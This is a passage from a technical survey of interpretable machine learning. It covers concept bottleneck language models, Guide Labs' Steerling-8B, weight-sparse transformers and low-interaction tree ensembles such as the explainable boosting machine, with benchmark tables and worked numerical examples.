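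They trained the language model and the concept layer to reproduce these scores, then fitted the label predictor. The table compares the result with the same language model, RoBERTa, fine-tuned without concepts.

| Dataset | Without concepts | Uncorrected scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Yelp (reviews) | 97.8% | 93.1% | 98.1% |
| AG News (news topics) | 95.1% | 90.1% | 94.5% |
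| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 99.3% |

The correction closes almost the whole gap, but it uses the correct label to do so. Suppose a positive review praises the lobster and complains about the price. ChatGPT listed "overpriced" as a concept for the negative class, so the correction sets that concept's score to 0 even though the complaint is in the text. To reproduce that 0, the concept layer has to judge whether the review is positive overall. CUB's species-level labels have the same problem. The uncorrected scores are probably a fairer measure of how well the concepts alone support the prediction.

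An experiment on deleting concepts supports the same conclusion. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from the finished Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found a complaint about price in 2,162 of them. The other 564 either contain a price complaint that the second model missed or had received a high "overpriced" score for some other reason.

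Crowdworkers also rated how well each concept's name matched the texts that activated it most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a rival model whose concept labels came from a large language model. However, the rival had only 1,000 labelled texts per dataset to learn from, and both models scored 3.47 on film reviews. One of the reviews that most activated "clever and unexpected humor" mocks a film for treating knees in the crotch as funny. Because the crowdworkers rated only high-scoring texts, they couldn't detect the problem with the correction, which appears when a text contains a concept but gets a low score.

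### Steering generated text

For generation, Sun and colleagues placed concept units and unnamed units side by side after the language model Llama 3 8B. The logit for each token is a weighted sum of both, so the unnamed units act as a side channel. If the unnamed units also encode the topic, the output layer can give the concept units little or no weight, and a user who switches on "sport" may still get business news.

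Sun and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier to recognise the concept from the unnamed units, and at the same time trained the unnamed units to make that classifier fail. If the classifier gives concept $i$ the probability $p_i$, the unnamed units minimise

$$L_e = \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With four topics, this loss is 0 when the classifier gives one topic 100% probability and −1.39 when it gives each topic 25%. Minimising it therefore pushes the units towards carrying no information about the topic. After training, the designer discards the classifier.

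To test steering, the researchers set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens, and had another classifier judge whether the text fitted the chosen concept. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a separate language model.

| Dataset | Concepts | Steering success, no adversary | Steering success, with adversary | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, with adversary |
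|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 116.2 |
| Yelp | 2 | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| AG News | 4 | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 18.3 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 37.6 |

The adversarial training clearly works, but Sun and colleagues overstate the contrast when they call steering without it close to random. Steering without it succeeded 21% of the time, while picking one of the 14 classes at random would succeed 7% of the time. They regard the differences in perplexity as harmless because disfluent text can reach a perplexity of about 500, but perplexity on Yelp nearly doubled.

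The adversary was linear, so the unnamed units may still encode the topic in a form that a linear classifier misses. A more basic limit is that the concepts were only the datasets' class labels, so a reader can see that the model is writing sports news but not why it chose a particular word. Such broad concepts can be enough for a narrow purpose. In a chatbot with four concept units, two detected whether a request was harmful with 99.96% accuracy, and two steered the reply towards a benign or a toxic answer with a 91% success rate.

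Both designs have a single concept layer near the output. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) instead inserts concept bottlenecks layer by layer.

### Steerling-8B and its 33,000 named concepts

The company Guide Labs trained a language model with concepts from the start instead of adding them to a finished model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. All results below for this model are the company's own.

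Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It generates text in blocks, filling the positions within a block in any order while earlier blocks stay fixed. A user can measure what a word in the prompt contributed by masking it and seeing how the output changes. Such masked prompts resemble the text the model was trained on.

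Guide Labs built its own list of concepts with a pipeline called Atlas because no existing list was broad enough. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how a language model tagged 44 million short passages of web text, academic writing, mathematics and code. The pipeline grouped the 14 million distinct tags into about 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine" or a formal tone, and a smaller trained model then labelled 11 billion passages. In a blind test on a sample of concepts, people rated how well a name fitted a concept's characteristic words. Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names taken from similar concepts. These ratings support the names, but the test did not check whether Steerling-8B's concept scores match them.

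The labels apply to whole passages, while the model scores individual tokens. Training therefore combines the scores $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ over the masked tokens $t$ of a passage:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

With token scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the passage score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93. One token that clearly expresses the concept is enough to give the passage a high score, and the model has to learn on its own which token that is.

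The concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer. It splits the hidden state $h$ into a part $\hat k$ built from the named concepts, a part $\hat u$ built from about 100,000 concepts that the model discovers during training, and a residual $\varepsilon$. Since the output layer is linear, the logit of a token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$$

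In an invented example, the word "goal" has a logit of 5.0, with 2.0 from named concepts, 2.2 from discovered ones and 0.8 from the residual. These parts add up exactly to the logit, but they would do so for any concept scores, because the residual makes up the difference. If every concept score were zero, the residual would contribute 5.0 and the prediction would be the same. Guide Labs calls such a split "practically vacuous" in its technical report. During training, it therefore randomly drops the residual and adds losses meant to keep the residual's share small.

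According to Guide Labs, over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module, and removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the residual does not dominate, but the 84% includes the discovered concepts, so the share of the named ones can be much lower. Guide Labs interprets a discovered concept by looking at the vocabulary words that its embedding favours most (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*). The concept is thus named only after the model has learned it, with the same risk of a wrong name as for the units of a sparse autoencoder.

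*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release, argues that training the scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The post bases this objection on the model's design and does not test it. The objection doesn't hold for edits, because changing one concept's score while the other terms stay fixed shifts the logit by a known amount. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) uses such edits to suppress the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for explosives. The objection is stronger for unedited predictions, where the residual can compensate for a wrong score.

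Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3), which each used about twice as much training compute. Llama 3 8B reached 60.0 with about 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B, and OLMo 2 7B reached 67.3 with about four times as much. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of its rivals on average. That roughly fits the rivals' mean of 57.8, but the average does not show that Steerling-8B trails OLMo 2 by almost 16 points.

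These models differ in much more than the concept module, so the comparison can't isolate how much interpretability worsens performance. Guide Labs measured that more directly by training smaller models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module slightly increased the prediction loss, and the increase did not grow with scale. Four measures of interpretability improved with scale, including how accurately the model detects concepts. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* reports that, for a fixed amount of computing power, some of these measures improve more with a larger model and others with more training text.

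### Training with most weights at zero

A concept module makes the last step of a language model readable but doesn't change the many layers before it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the layers themselves readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code with almost all weights at zero. Each neuron connects to only a few of the channels (single numbers) in the hidden state, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many channels.

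After each ordinary training update, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.7, the result is 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The program starts with all weights in use and gradually lowers the share it keeps, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A later update can make a zeroed weight large enough to keep.

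To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performs it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons or channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. To search for the circuit, they trained an on-off switch for every node, minimising the task error and the number of active nodes together. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training text, rather than setting it to zero.

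One task is to close a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

1. In the earliest layer, two neurons process the opening mark. One produces a positive signal for either kind of mark, and so detects a quotation mark. The other produces a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
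2. In a later layer, an attention head computes a weighted average over the earlier tokens. It uses the detector's signal to set the weights and averages the signal for the type of mark.

Suppose the opening mark gets a weight of 0.9 and its type signal is +2 for a double mark, while the other tokens have a signal of 0. The head then outputs +1.8, which favours a closing double mark. For an opening single mark, it outputs −1.8.

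Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by freezing nodes at their average values. A circuit still performed its task when everything else was frozen, and freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect.

A circuit for nested lists predicted errors that nobody had yet seen. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold to decide whether to close one bracket or two. The average falls as the list gets longer, so the circuit implied that the model should fail on long nested lists. The complete model did fail on them, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

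The three circuits the researchers studied by hand were favourable cases, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day's work, and the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly readable.

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights shrinks the circuits further but worsens its predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and better predictions. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of similar ability. They think sparse models will probably never match the efficiency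 of ordinary networks.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up, tested whether a reader can make sense of a single weight. It examined the coding model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models. This result strengthens the case for sparse weights but does not extend it to large models.

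### Named concepts or small circuits

| | Concept bottleneck language model | Steerling-8B (self-reported) | Weight-sparse transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader can inspect | Up to 476 concepts for classification, 2 to 14 for generation | About 33,000 named and 100,000 discovered concepts | Connections within small circuits |
| What stays hard to read | How the model computes its concept scores, and any unnamed units | How the model computes its concept scores, and the residual | Circuits for complex tasks |
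| Scale | 8 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| Cost | About the same training time as fine-tuning | Small, constant increase in loss | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |

If a concept model wrongly activates "sport", a user can see and correct the error but cannot see how the model arrived at it. A circuit shows the calculation, but a researcher has to work out what each node means for each task. A concept layer is the practical choice for someone who needs a text classifier now, provided that the concept labels do not depend on the class.

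Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to understand ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with small translation layers that convert activations between the two. When they edited the sparse model's activations to change the type of quotation mark and translated the edit to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line with a colon instead of a line break, had a weaker effect.

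## Limiting how many features a tree ensemble can combine

Tabular data don't need a concept layer, because the columns usually have names already. A tree ensemble for such data becomes readable if the designer limits its interaction order (the number of features each tree can combine). The simplest way is to keep every tree shallow.

### Why depth limits the interaction order

A leaf contributes to a prediction only when the input passes every test on the path to it. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, therefore write an ensemble as a sum over all its leaves:

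$$f(x) = \sum_m v_m \prod_{j \in S_m} I\big(l_{mj} \le x_j < u_{mj}\big)$$

The value $v_m$ of leaf $m$ already includes the weight of its tree. $S_m$ is the set of features on the path to the leaf. The indicator $I$ equals 1 when feature $j$ lies between the limits $l_{mj}$ and $u_{mj}$ that the tests impose, and 0 otherwise. If the path has $d$ tests, the leaf's contribution depends on at most $d$ different features. Adding up the leaves does not combine features any further, so the interaction order of the whole ensemble is at most $d$.

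Suppose a tree that predicts bicycle rentals splits first on whether the hour is before ten in the morning and then on whether the day is a working day. The leaf for early hours on working days adds 12 rentals to the prediction. This leaf depends on two features, so it belongs to the interaction between the hour and the type of day. If the second split were on whether the hour is before seven, the leaf would depend only on the hour and would belong to the main effect of the hour.

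At depth 1, each tree splits only once, so the ensemble has only main effects, with at most one curve per feature. Depth 2 adds interactions between pairs of features, so an ensemble with $p$ features has at most $p(p+1)/2$ effects. Depth 3 adds interactions among three features. Yang and colleagues stop there because four-feature interactions are hard even for a computer to process. With 50 intervals per feature, the table for one such interaction would have 6.25 million cells.

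Shallow trees also have fewer leaves. A hundred trees of depth 2 have at most 400 leaves, compared with 3,200 for a hundred trees of depth 5, so a designer who lowers the depth usually has to add trees. The extra trees make the curves and heat maps more detailed but cannot raise the interaction order.

### Further constraints on the splits

Some programs let the designer list the feature combinations that a tree may use. If the designer permits only the pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_2, x_3)$, the model cannot contain an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_3$. According to Yang and colleagues, a designer who lists every pair can grow trees more than two splits deep and still have no interactions among more than two features. For example, one path might split on the hour four times and on the type of day once.

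This works only if the program applies the list to the whole path. A program that compared each question only with the one before it could allow a path that uses $x_1$, then $x_2$, then $x_3$, and the leaf would depend on all three. To check a finished model, the designer can count the distinct features on every path.

A monotonicity constraint makes a feature's effect move in one direction only. In a credit model, a higher income should not lower the score, but noise in the data can produce such dips. To prevent them, the training algorithm rejects any split on income that would give the lower incomes the higher prediction. The designer can also limit the number of bins, the intervals into which a feature's values are grouped before the algorithm looks for thresholds. With 20 bins, the curve of a feature's effect can have at most 19 steps.

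In tests by Yang and colleagues, these two constraints did little harm to predictive performance. On simulated credit applications, the researchers required the predicted odds of approval to rise with the size of the mortgage and fall with the share of available credit in use, and allowed 20 bins. The AUC of a depth-2 ensemble stayed at about 0.754. On data about credit card defaults in Taiwan, with a monotonicity constraint on all 18 features, the AUC fell from about 0.774 to 0.772. The curves became visibly less jagged in both cases.

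### The explainable boosting machine

An ordinary depth-2 ensemble may use any pair that happens to reduce the error. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Lou, Caruana and colleagues developed in 2012 and 2013, instead fits the main effects first and then adds selected pairs. The open-source package InterpretML contains a widely used version. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, and Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*, describe the procedure:

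1. The program starts from a constant prediction and computes the residuals, which are the errors that remain.
2. It fits a small tree to the residuals using only one feature, multiplies the tree's output by a small learning rate, adds the result to the model and updates the residuals.
3. It does the same for every other feature in turn, and then starts again with the first. Training can take as many as ten thousand iterations.
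4. A screening method called FAST ranks all pairs of features by how much they could reduce the remaining error, and the program keeps the best ones.
5. The program boosts again in the same round-robin fashion, but each tree now uses the two features of one chosen pair.
6. For each feature, the program adds up all the trees into one curve. For each pair, it adds them up into one heat map.

Because the learning rate is small, the order of the features hardly matters. Suppose the actual temperature and the felt temperature carry the same information, and the model underestimates rentals on warm days by 30. With a learning rate of 1, whichever feature came first would take all 30. With a rate of 0.01, the first takes 0.3 and the second 0.297, so in the end they share the effect almost equally.

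FAST has to be quick, because 100 features form 4,950 pairs. For each pair, it cuts both features once, which divides the data into four quadrants, and fits a constant to the residuals in each quadrant. With squared error, the best constant is the mean residual $\bar r_q$, and the total error falls by

$$\sum_{q=1}^{4} n_q\, \bar r_q^{\,2}$$

where $n_q$ is the number of rows in quadrant $q$. Suppose every quadrant has 100 rows. For the hour and the type of day, the mean residuals are +40 on working mornings, −40 on free mornings, −40 on working nights and +40 on free nights, so the error falls by 640,000. For temperature and humidity, the means are +5, −5, −5 and +5, and the error falls by only 10,000. FAST ranks the hour and the type of day first.

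The designer chooses how many pairs to keep. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) gives InterpretML's default as "5x", or five times as many pairs as features. With ten features, that would be 50 pairs, more than the 45 that exist, so a designer who wants only a few heat maps has to choose a smaller number. Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote that the EBM had no built-in monotonicity constraint and that correcting its curves after training could introduce bias. Since packages change, a designer who needs monotone curves should check the version in use.

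### Pairs that the screening misses

FAST can miss two kinds of interaction. The first is an effect that oscillates, such as the product of two sine waves, because its positive and negative patches largely cancel out within each quadrant and leave all four means close to zero. The second is a weak interaction among correlated features, because the main effects absorb part of it and pairs that merely resemble a stronger interaction can rank above it.

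Hu and colleagues showed both failures in simulations with 30 features, ten of which affected the outcome. In data with eight interacting pairs and correlated features, the EBM's ten highest-ranked pairs left out the same two of the eight whether there were 50,000 rows or 500,000. The EBM also missed both sine interactions in data with oscillating effects and correlated features.

Their own method, GAMI-Tree, keeps the two stages but uses trees with a straight line or a simple curve in each leaf instead of a constant, so they need fewer splits to follow a slope. To screen the pairs, it fits small trees of this kind to each one instead of four constants. Boosting picks the most useful effect at each step instead of taking all of them in turn. After fitting the pairs, the program returns to the main effects and then screens the pairs again, for up to five rounds by default.

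The repetition matters because correlated features distort the main effects when the program fits those effects alone. In one simulation, the EBM showed a curved effect for a feature that had no influence on the outcome but was correlated with features that did. GAMI-Tree's first round produced a similar false curve. Its second round added a nearly opposite curve that cancelled the first.

The table gives the mean squared error on test data for the simulations with 500,000 rows and correlated features. Noise alone contributes an error of about 0.25. XGBoost is a widely used gradient boosting program that can combine more than two features. GAMI-Net is a neural network with a separate small network for each effect, and also chooses its pairs with FAST.

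| Interactions in the data | XGBoost | EBM | GAMI-Net | GAMI-Tree, one round | GAMI-Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs of the ten features | 0.486 | 0.694 | 0.261 | 0.563 | 0.269 |
| Eight pairs of different shapes | 0.346 | 0.354 | 0.308 | 0.335 | 0.259 |
| Four pairs, two of them oscillating | 0.321 | 0.457 | 0.443 | 0.280 | 0.270 |
| Six pairs and two triples | 0.384 | 0.768 | 0.334 | 0.700 | 0.337 |

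GAMI-Tree and GAMI-Net do about equally well when FAST finds the right pairs, and both correct the main effects after adding interactions. The EBM does not make this correction, which probably explains most of its error in the first and last rows. Three-way interactions add little to GAMI-Tree's error here because the features are correlated, so lower-order effects can approximate them. When the features were uncorrelated, the three-way interactions mattered, and XGBoost's error of 0.321 was well below the 0.555 to 0.571 of the models limited to pairs.

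These simulations suit GAMI-Tree because its developers designed them and the outcome contained little noise. With yes-or-no outcomes, all the methods had very similar AUCs, and the extra rounds hardly improved them.

### Choosing features and pairs with an opaque model

A recent alternative to FAST uses a foundation model, a large model that its developers pretrained for many tasks. TabPFN is a transformer trained on artificial tables. Given a new table, it reads the labelled rows as context and predicts the missing labels without further training. It predicts well but is opaque. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use it only to decide which interactions an EBM should contain. Their method, TabDistill, has four steps:

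1. TabPFN receives the dataset.
2. For each row, a method called SPEX masks different subsets of the features and records how TabPFN's prediction changes. From these changes, it estimates which combinations of features mattered for that row.
3. The program counts how often each combination appears across the rows and keeps the most frequent ones.
4. An ordinary EBM learns the shape of these interactions from the data.

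Jia and colleagues compared TabDistill with FAST on 79 datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten features each, some of them from the TabArena benchmark. They allowed the EBM between one and eight interactions and ranked nine methods of choosing them. TabDistill's average rank was 3.52 on regression and 3.05 on classification, compared with 4.64 and 3.81 for FAST. The choice of method mattered most when the EBM could have only a few interactions. TabDistill was also more stable, keeping 82% of its eight interactions when it selected them from 200 samples instead of 500, compared with 55% for FAST.

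Average ranks do not measure how much accuracy a designer could gain. The method is also slow enough that Jia and colleagues limited it to 500 queries per explanation. TabDistill can select triples of features, which FAST cannot, but a triple is harder to show in a chart than a pair.

Schwartz and colleagues similarly used an opaque model to choose features for credit scoring. They trained XGBoost on loan data from Lending Club and applied SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides each prediction among the features. They then trained an EBM on only the ten most important features, 88.5% fewer than the original number, and reported performance comparable to XGBoost's.

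Errors in the post-hoc explanation do less harm here than when people rely on it to understand the model. If SHAP or SPEX is wrong about a feature, the EBM may use poorly chosen features, but its curves still show exactly how it predicts. The selection does need checking, because if the opaque model relies on a shortcut, the explanation will pick out the features that the shortcut uses.

### Confidence intervals for the curves

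An EBM trained on a new sample from the same population would produce somewhat different curves, so a bump at age 43 could be a real effect or an accident of the data. The usual check is the bootstrap, which retrains the model on many random resamples and measures how much the curves vary. This is slow and has little theoretical justification for boosting.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, change the boosting step so that they can calculate the uncertainty directly. Ordinary boosting adds each new tree $t_b$ to the model. Their version keeps a running average for each feature:

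$$f_b = \frac{b-1}{b}\, f_{b-1} + \frac{\lambda}{b}\, t_b$$

where $b$ counts the rounds and $\lambda$ is the learning rate. As the rounds continue, the average settles on a kernel ridge regression, in which every point on a feature's curve is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. If $r_k(x)$ is the list of weights for feature $k$ and $\hat\sigma$ is the estimated noise, a 95% interval for the curve is

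$$\hat f_k(x) \pm 1.96\, \hat\sigma\, \lVert r_k(x) \rVert$$

With a noise of 10 rentals and weights of length 0.2, the true curve should lie within about 4 rentals of the fitted one. The time needed to compute an interval depends on the number of bins and features, not the number of rows. Averaging shrinks the curves towards zero. One version of the method multiplies them back up, and another avoids the shrinkage by leaving out a feature's own earlier trees when computing the residuals.

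In a simulation with 1,000 rows and five features, the new intervals covered the target 95.1% of the time, compared with 29.0% for the bootstrap intervals. With 20 features, coverage was 94.8% and 51.1%. The new method was also three to nine times as fast, but its predictions were worse. With five features, its error was 0.661, compared with 0.514 for the ordinary EBM, and with 20 features it was 1.004, compared with 0.583.

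The coverage figures may make the bootstrap look worse than it is. With five features, the new intervals were 2.61 wide and the bootstrap intervals 0.39. An interval meant to contain 95% of new outcomes has to be about four times as wide as the model's typical error, which comes to 2.6 for the new method. If Fang and colleagues counted how often the intervals contained noisy outcomes rather than the true function, even a correct bootstrap interval for the function would fail.

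On three of four real datasets, each with around 100 features, the new method's error was close to the ordinary EBM's. On the fourth and largest, it cut training time from about an hour to 29 seconds but raised the error from 0.013 to 0.142. The method so far covers only main effects and numerical outcomes with constant noise, so readers cannot yet use it to check whether a patch on a heat map is real.

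### Random planted forests

The EBM is based on gradient boosting, while *Random Planted Forest* (Hiabu, Mammen and Meyer, 2021) adapts the random forest. It replaces each tree in the forest with a family of trees, each representing one effect. A family starts with one tree per feature, and all its trees grow at the same time. A tree for an interaction between two features descends from a main-effect tree, and a tree for three features descends from a tree for two. The designer can limit how many features a tree may combine or leave the number open.

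To see how a family grows, suppose the data contain four situations, each with the same number of rows. Rentals are 90 above average on working mornings, 50 below on working nights, 30 below on free mornings and 10 below on free nights.

1. The program looks for the split that reduces the squared error most and splits the tree for the hour. Mornings get +30 and nights get −30. The residuals are now +60, −20, −60 and +20.
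2. The best remaining split divides the "morning" leaf by the type of day. Since the type of day does not belong in the tree for the hour, the program starts a new tree for the pair, with +60 for working mornings and −60 for free ones.
3. The tree for the hour keeps its "morning" leaf with the value +30. The prediction for a working morning is the average plus 30 plus 60.

An ordinary tree would have replaced the "morning" leaf with the two new leaves, hiding the effect of the hour alone. The family keeps that effect as a separate curve, although the effects still need adjusting before each has a unique meaning.

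The algorithm fits each family to a random resample of the rows. At each step, it considers only a random share of the possible combinations of tree and feature, and it tries only a few random thresholds in each leaf. As in an ordinary random forest, this randomness makes the families less correlated. In the simulations, 50 families were enough, and the number of splits per family affected the results most. The model leaves out real effects if there are too few splits and fits the noise if there are too many.

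Hiabu and colleagues ran each simulation with 500 rows and a noise variance of 1. In the sparse additive settings, only two of up to 30 features mattered. The table gives the mean squared distance between the fitted function and the true one. The splines are an additive model made of smooth curves.

| Method | Smooth curves, 2 of 30 features matter | Curves with jumps, 2 of 30 features matter | Smooth curves, all 10 features matter |
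|---|---|---|---|
| Splines, main effects | 0.058 | 0.375 | 0.118 |
| Planted forest, main effects | 0.088 | 0.128 | 0.353 |
| Planted forest, any order | 0.139 | 0.206 | 0.520 |
| XGBoost, main effects | 0.150 | 0.294 | 0.375 |
| EBM, main effects | 0.681 | 0.566 | 0.565 |
| Random forest | 0.428 | 0.499 | 5.924 |

Splines clearly perform best when the true curves are smooth, even though their settings were chosen automatically from the data, while Hiabu and colleagues selected the settings for the planted forest and XGBoost with knowledge of the true function. When the curves contain a jump, splines smooth it away, and the planted forest performs best. A designer who expects a sudden change, for example at a legal age limit, therefore has a reason to prefer trees.

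The EBM did badly because its round-robin training fits all 30 features, even though 28 have no effect on the outcome. This result is weaker evidence about the current software, because Hiabu and colleagues had to adapt an early version that could not yet handle regression in their setting.

When features interacted, the planted forest did better than XGBoost in some settings and worse in others. When three of 30 features had main effects and also interacted, the planted forest limited to pairs had an error of 0.313, compared with 0.366 for XGBoost. When the features acted only through interactions, its error was 0.732, compared with 0.604 for XGBoost and 0.576 for the planted forest without a limit. The planted forest was by far the best method when four features mattered and interacted, but XGBoost did better when there were ten.

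### The cost in accuracy

Yang and colleagues measured directly what each extra level of depth adds. They trained XGBoost with depths from 1 to 5 and compared it with splines, the EBM and GAMI-Net. The Friedman data are artificial, with 2,000 rows and ten features, of which five matter:

$$y = 5x_5 + 10x_4 + 20\left(x_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2) + \text{noise}$$

The table shows the test error (RMSE, lower is better) for these data and for the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals, and the AUC (higher is better) for credit card defaults in Taiwan.

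| Model | Friedman data (RMSE) | Bicycle rentals (RMSE) | Card defaults (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, depth 1 | 1.423 | 0.662 | 0.772 |
| XGBoost, depth 2 | 0.509 | 0.413 | 0.774 |
| XGBoost, depth 3 | 0.571 | 0.401 | 0.776 |
| XGBoost, depth 5 | 0.693 | 0.395 | 0.775 |
| Splines, main effects | 1.359 | 0.662 | 0.773 |
| EBM | 0.603 | 0.417 | 0.774 |
| GAMI-Net | 0.149 | 0.439 | 0.770 |

Pairs of features are essential for the Friedman data and the rentals, but larger combinations add little. On the Friedman data, deeper trees do worse because they fit three-way interactions that do not exist. On the rentals, depth 5 is slightly better than depth 2, with an error of 0.395 instead of 0.413. If these errors are in natural logarithms, a typical prediction is off by a factor of 1.48 instead of 1.51. For card defaults, main effects alone are almost as good as anything else, so a designer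 could leave out the pairs.

GAMI-Net has a large lead on the Friedman data because the formula behind the data is smooth. GAMI-Net's curves can follow a sine wave, while trees have to approximate it with steps. GAMI-Net ran with default settings while the other models were tuned, so its slightly worse results on the other two datasets may understate its performance.

Limiting depth keeps each chart readable, but it does not keep the number of charts small, and accuracy scores do not show how many there are. On the Friedman data, XGBoost at depth 2 was more accurate than the EBM but used about 45 pairs of features, while the EBM used about five and the true formula contains one. On the rentals data, XGBoost used all 28 possible pairs and the EBM used about 20.

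These results date from 2024 and do not include foundation models such as TabPFN. Jia and colleagues ranked several current models on small regression datasets from the PMLB collection. By mean absolute error, TabPFN had the best average rank at 1.63, followed by an EBM with four interactions from TabDistill at 2.26 and XGBoost at 3.30. Splines with the same interactions ranked 4.65, behind linear regression at 4.33. On small tables, then, an EBM can compete with XGBoost, and the opaque model closest to it in performance is now TabPFN.

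Koike tested larger datasets, mostly with default settings. The table gives the test error (RMSE), and its third row shows the error of XGBoost or a five-layer neural network, whichever was lower.

| Model | California house prices | Bicycle rentals per hour | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, main effects | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 |
| Better of two opaque models | 0.469 | 40.6 | 0.633 |
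| BAM, 15 components | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 |

In the same comparison, the EBM with pairs matched the opaque models on house prices and all three classification datasets, but did worse on rentals and wine. Tuning might have widened the gap, since it often improves XGBoost. Fang and colleagues tuned every model over 100 trials, and random forests and gradient boosting beat an EBM on their three datasets, although that EBM had only main effects.

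Even with a limit on interaction order, an EBM's heat map can be too jagged to compare with what experts know. Koike's own model, BAM, addresses this by making every component a single smooth hill or valley over two features. Training determines which features each component uses, as well as its position, height and width. A model of survival on the Titanic needs three such components, one of which raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class.

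With 15 components, BAM's error on the rentals was about a third higher than the error of the EBM with pairs and about a third lower than that of the EBM with main effects. On house prices and wine quality, BAM was less accurate than even the EBM with main effects. A single hill is easy to check against expert knowledge, but many effects don't have that shape, and adding components to capture them gives the reader more charts to inspect.

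## Splitting a tree ensemble into main effects and interactions

Training a shallow ensemble produces a list of trees. The limit on depth guarantees that an equivalent set of main effects and low-order interactions exists, but it must still be computed. The method that Yang and colleagues use changes no predictions, so the resulting charts represent the model exactly.

### From leaves to charts

The conversion starts from the sum over leaves in the previous section and has five steps:

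1. The program lists every leaf of every tree, with its value and the intervals in which the features must lie.
2. It assigns each leaf to the set of different features on its path.
3. It adds up all leaves that have the same set. A feature with $N$ thresholds gets a list of $N+1$ values, and a pair of features gets a table.
4. It purifies the tables, starting with the highest order. Whatever pairs can express moves out of the triples, whatever single features can express moves out of the pairs, and the averages of the main effects move into the intercept.
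5. It draws each main effect as a curve and each pair as a heat map. For a triple, it draws slices in which one or two features stay fixed.

The leaf in the previous section's example adds 12 rentals before ten o'clock on working days. Suppose a leaf in another tree adds 5 before nine o'clock on those days. In the combined table, the cell for eight o'clock on a working day holds 17 and the cell for nine o'clock holds 12.

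Interactions among more than three features are hard to compute and hard to display. Ten features form 210 possible four-way interactions. With 50 intervals per feature, each interaction has a table of millions of cells, which the program would have to average repeatedly along each of the four features. Showing one of these interactions in full would take 2,500 heat maps, one for each combination of values of the two features not on the axes.

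### Purifying a small table

Purification is necessary because the same predictions can come from very different effects. Take a model with two features that are each either low or high:

| | $x_2$ low | $x_2$ high |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ low | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1$ high | 2 | 8 |

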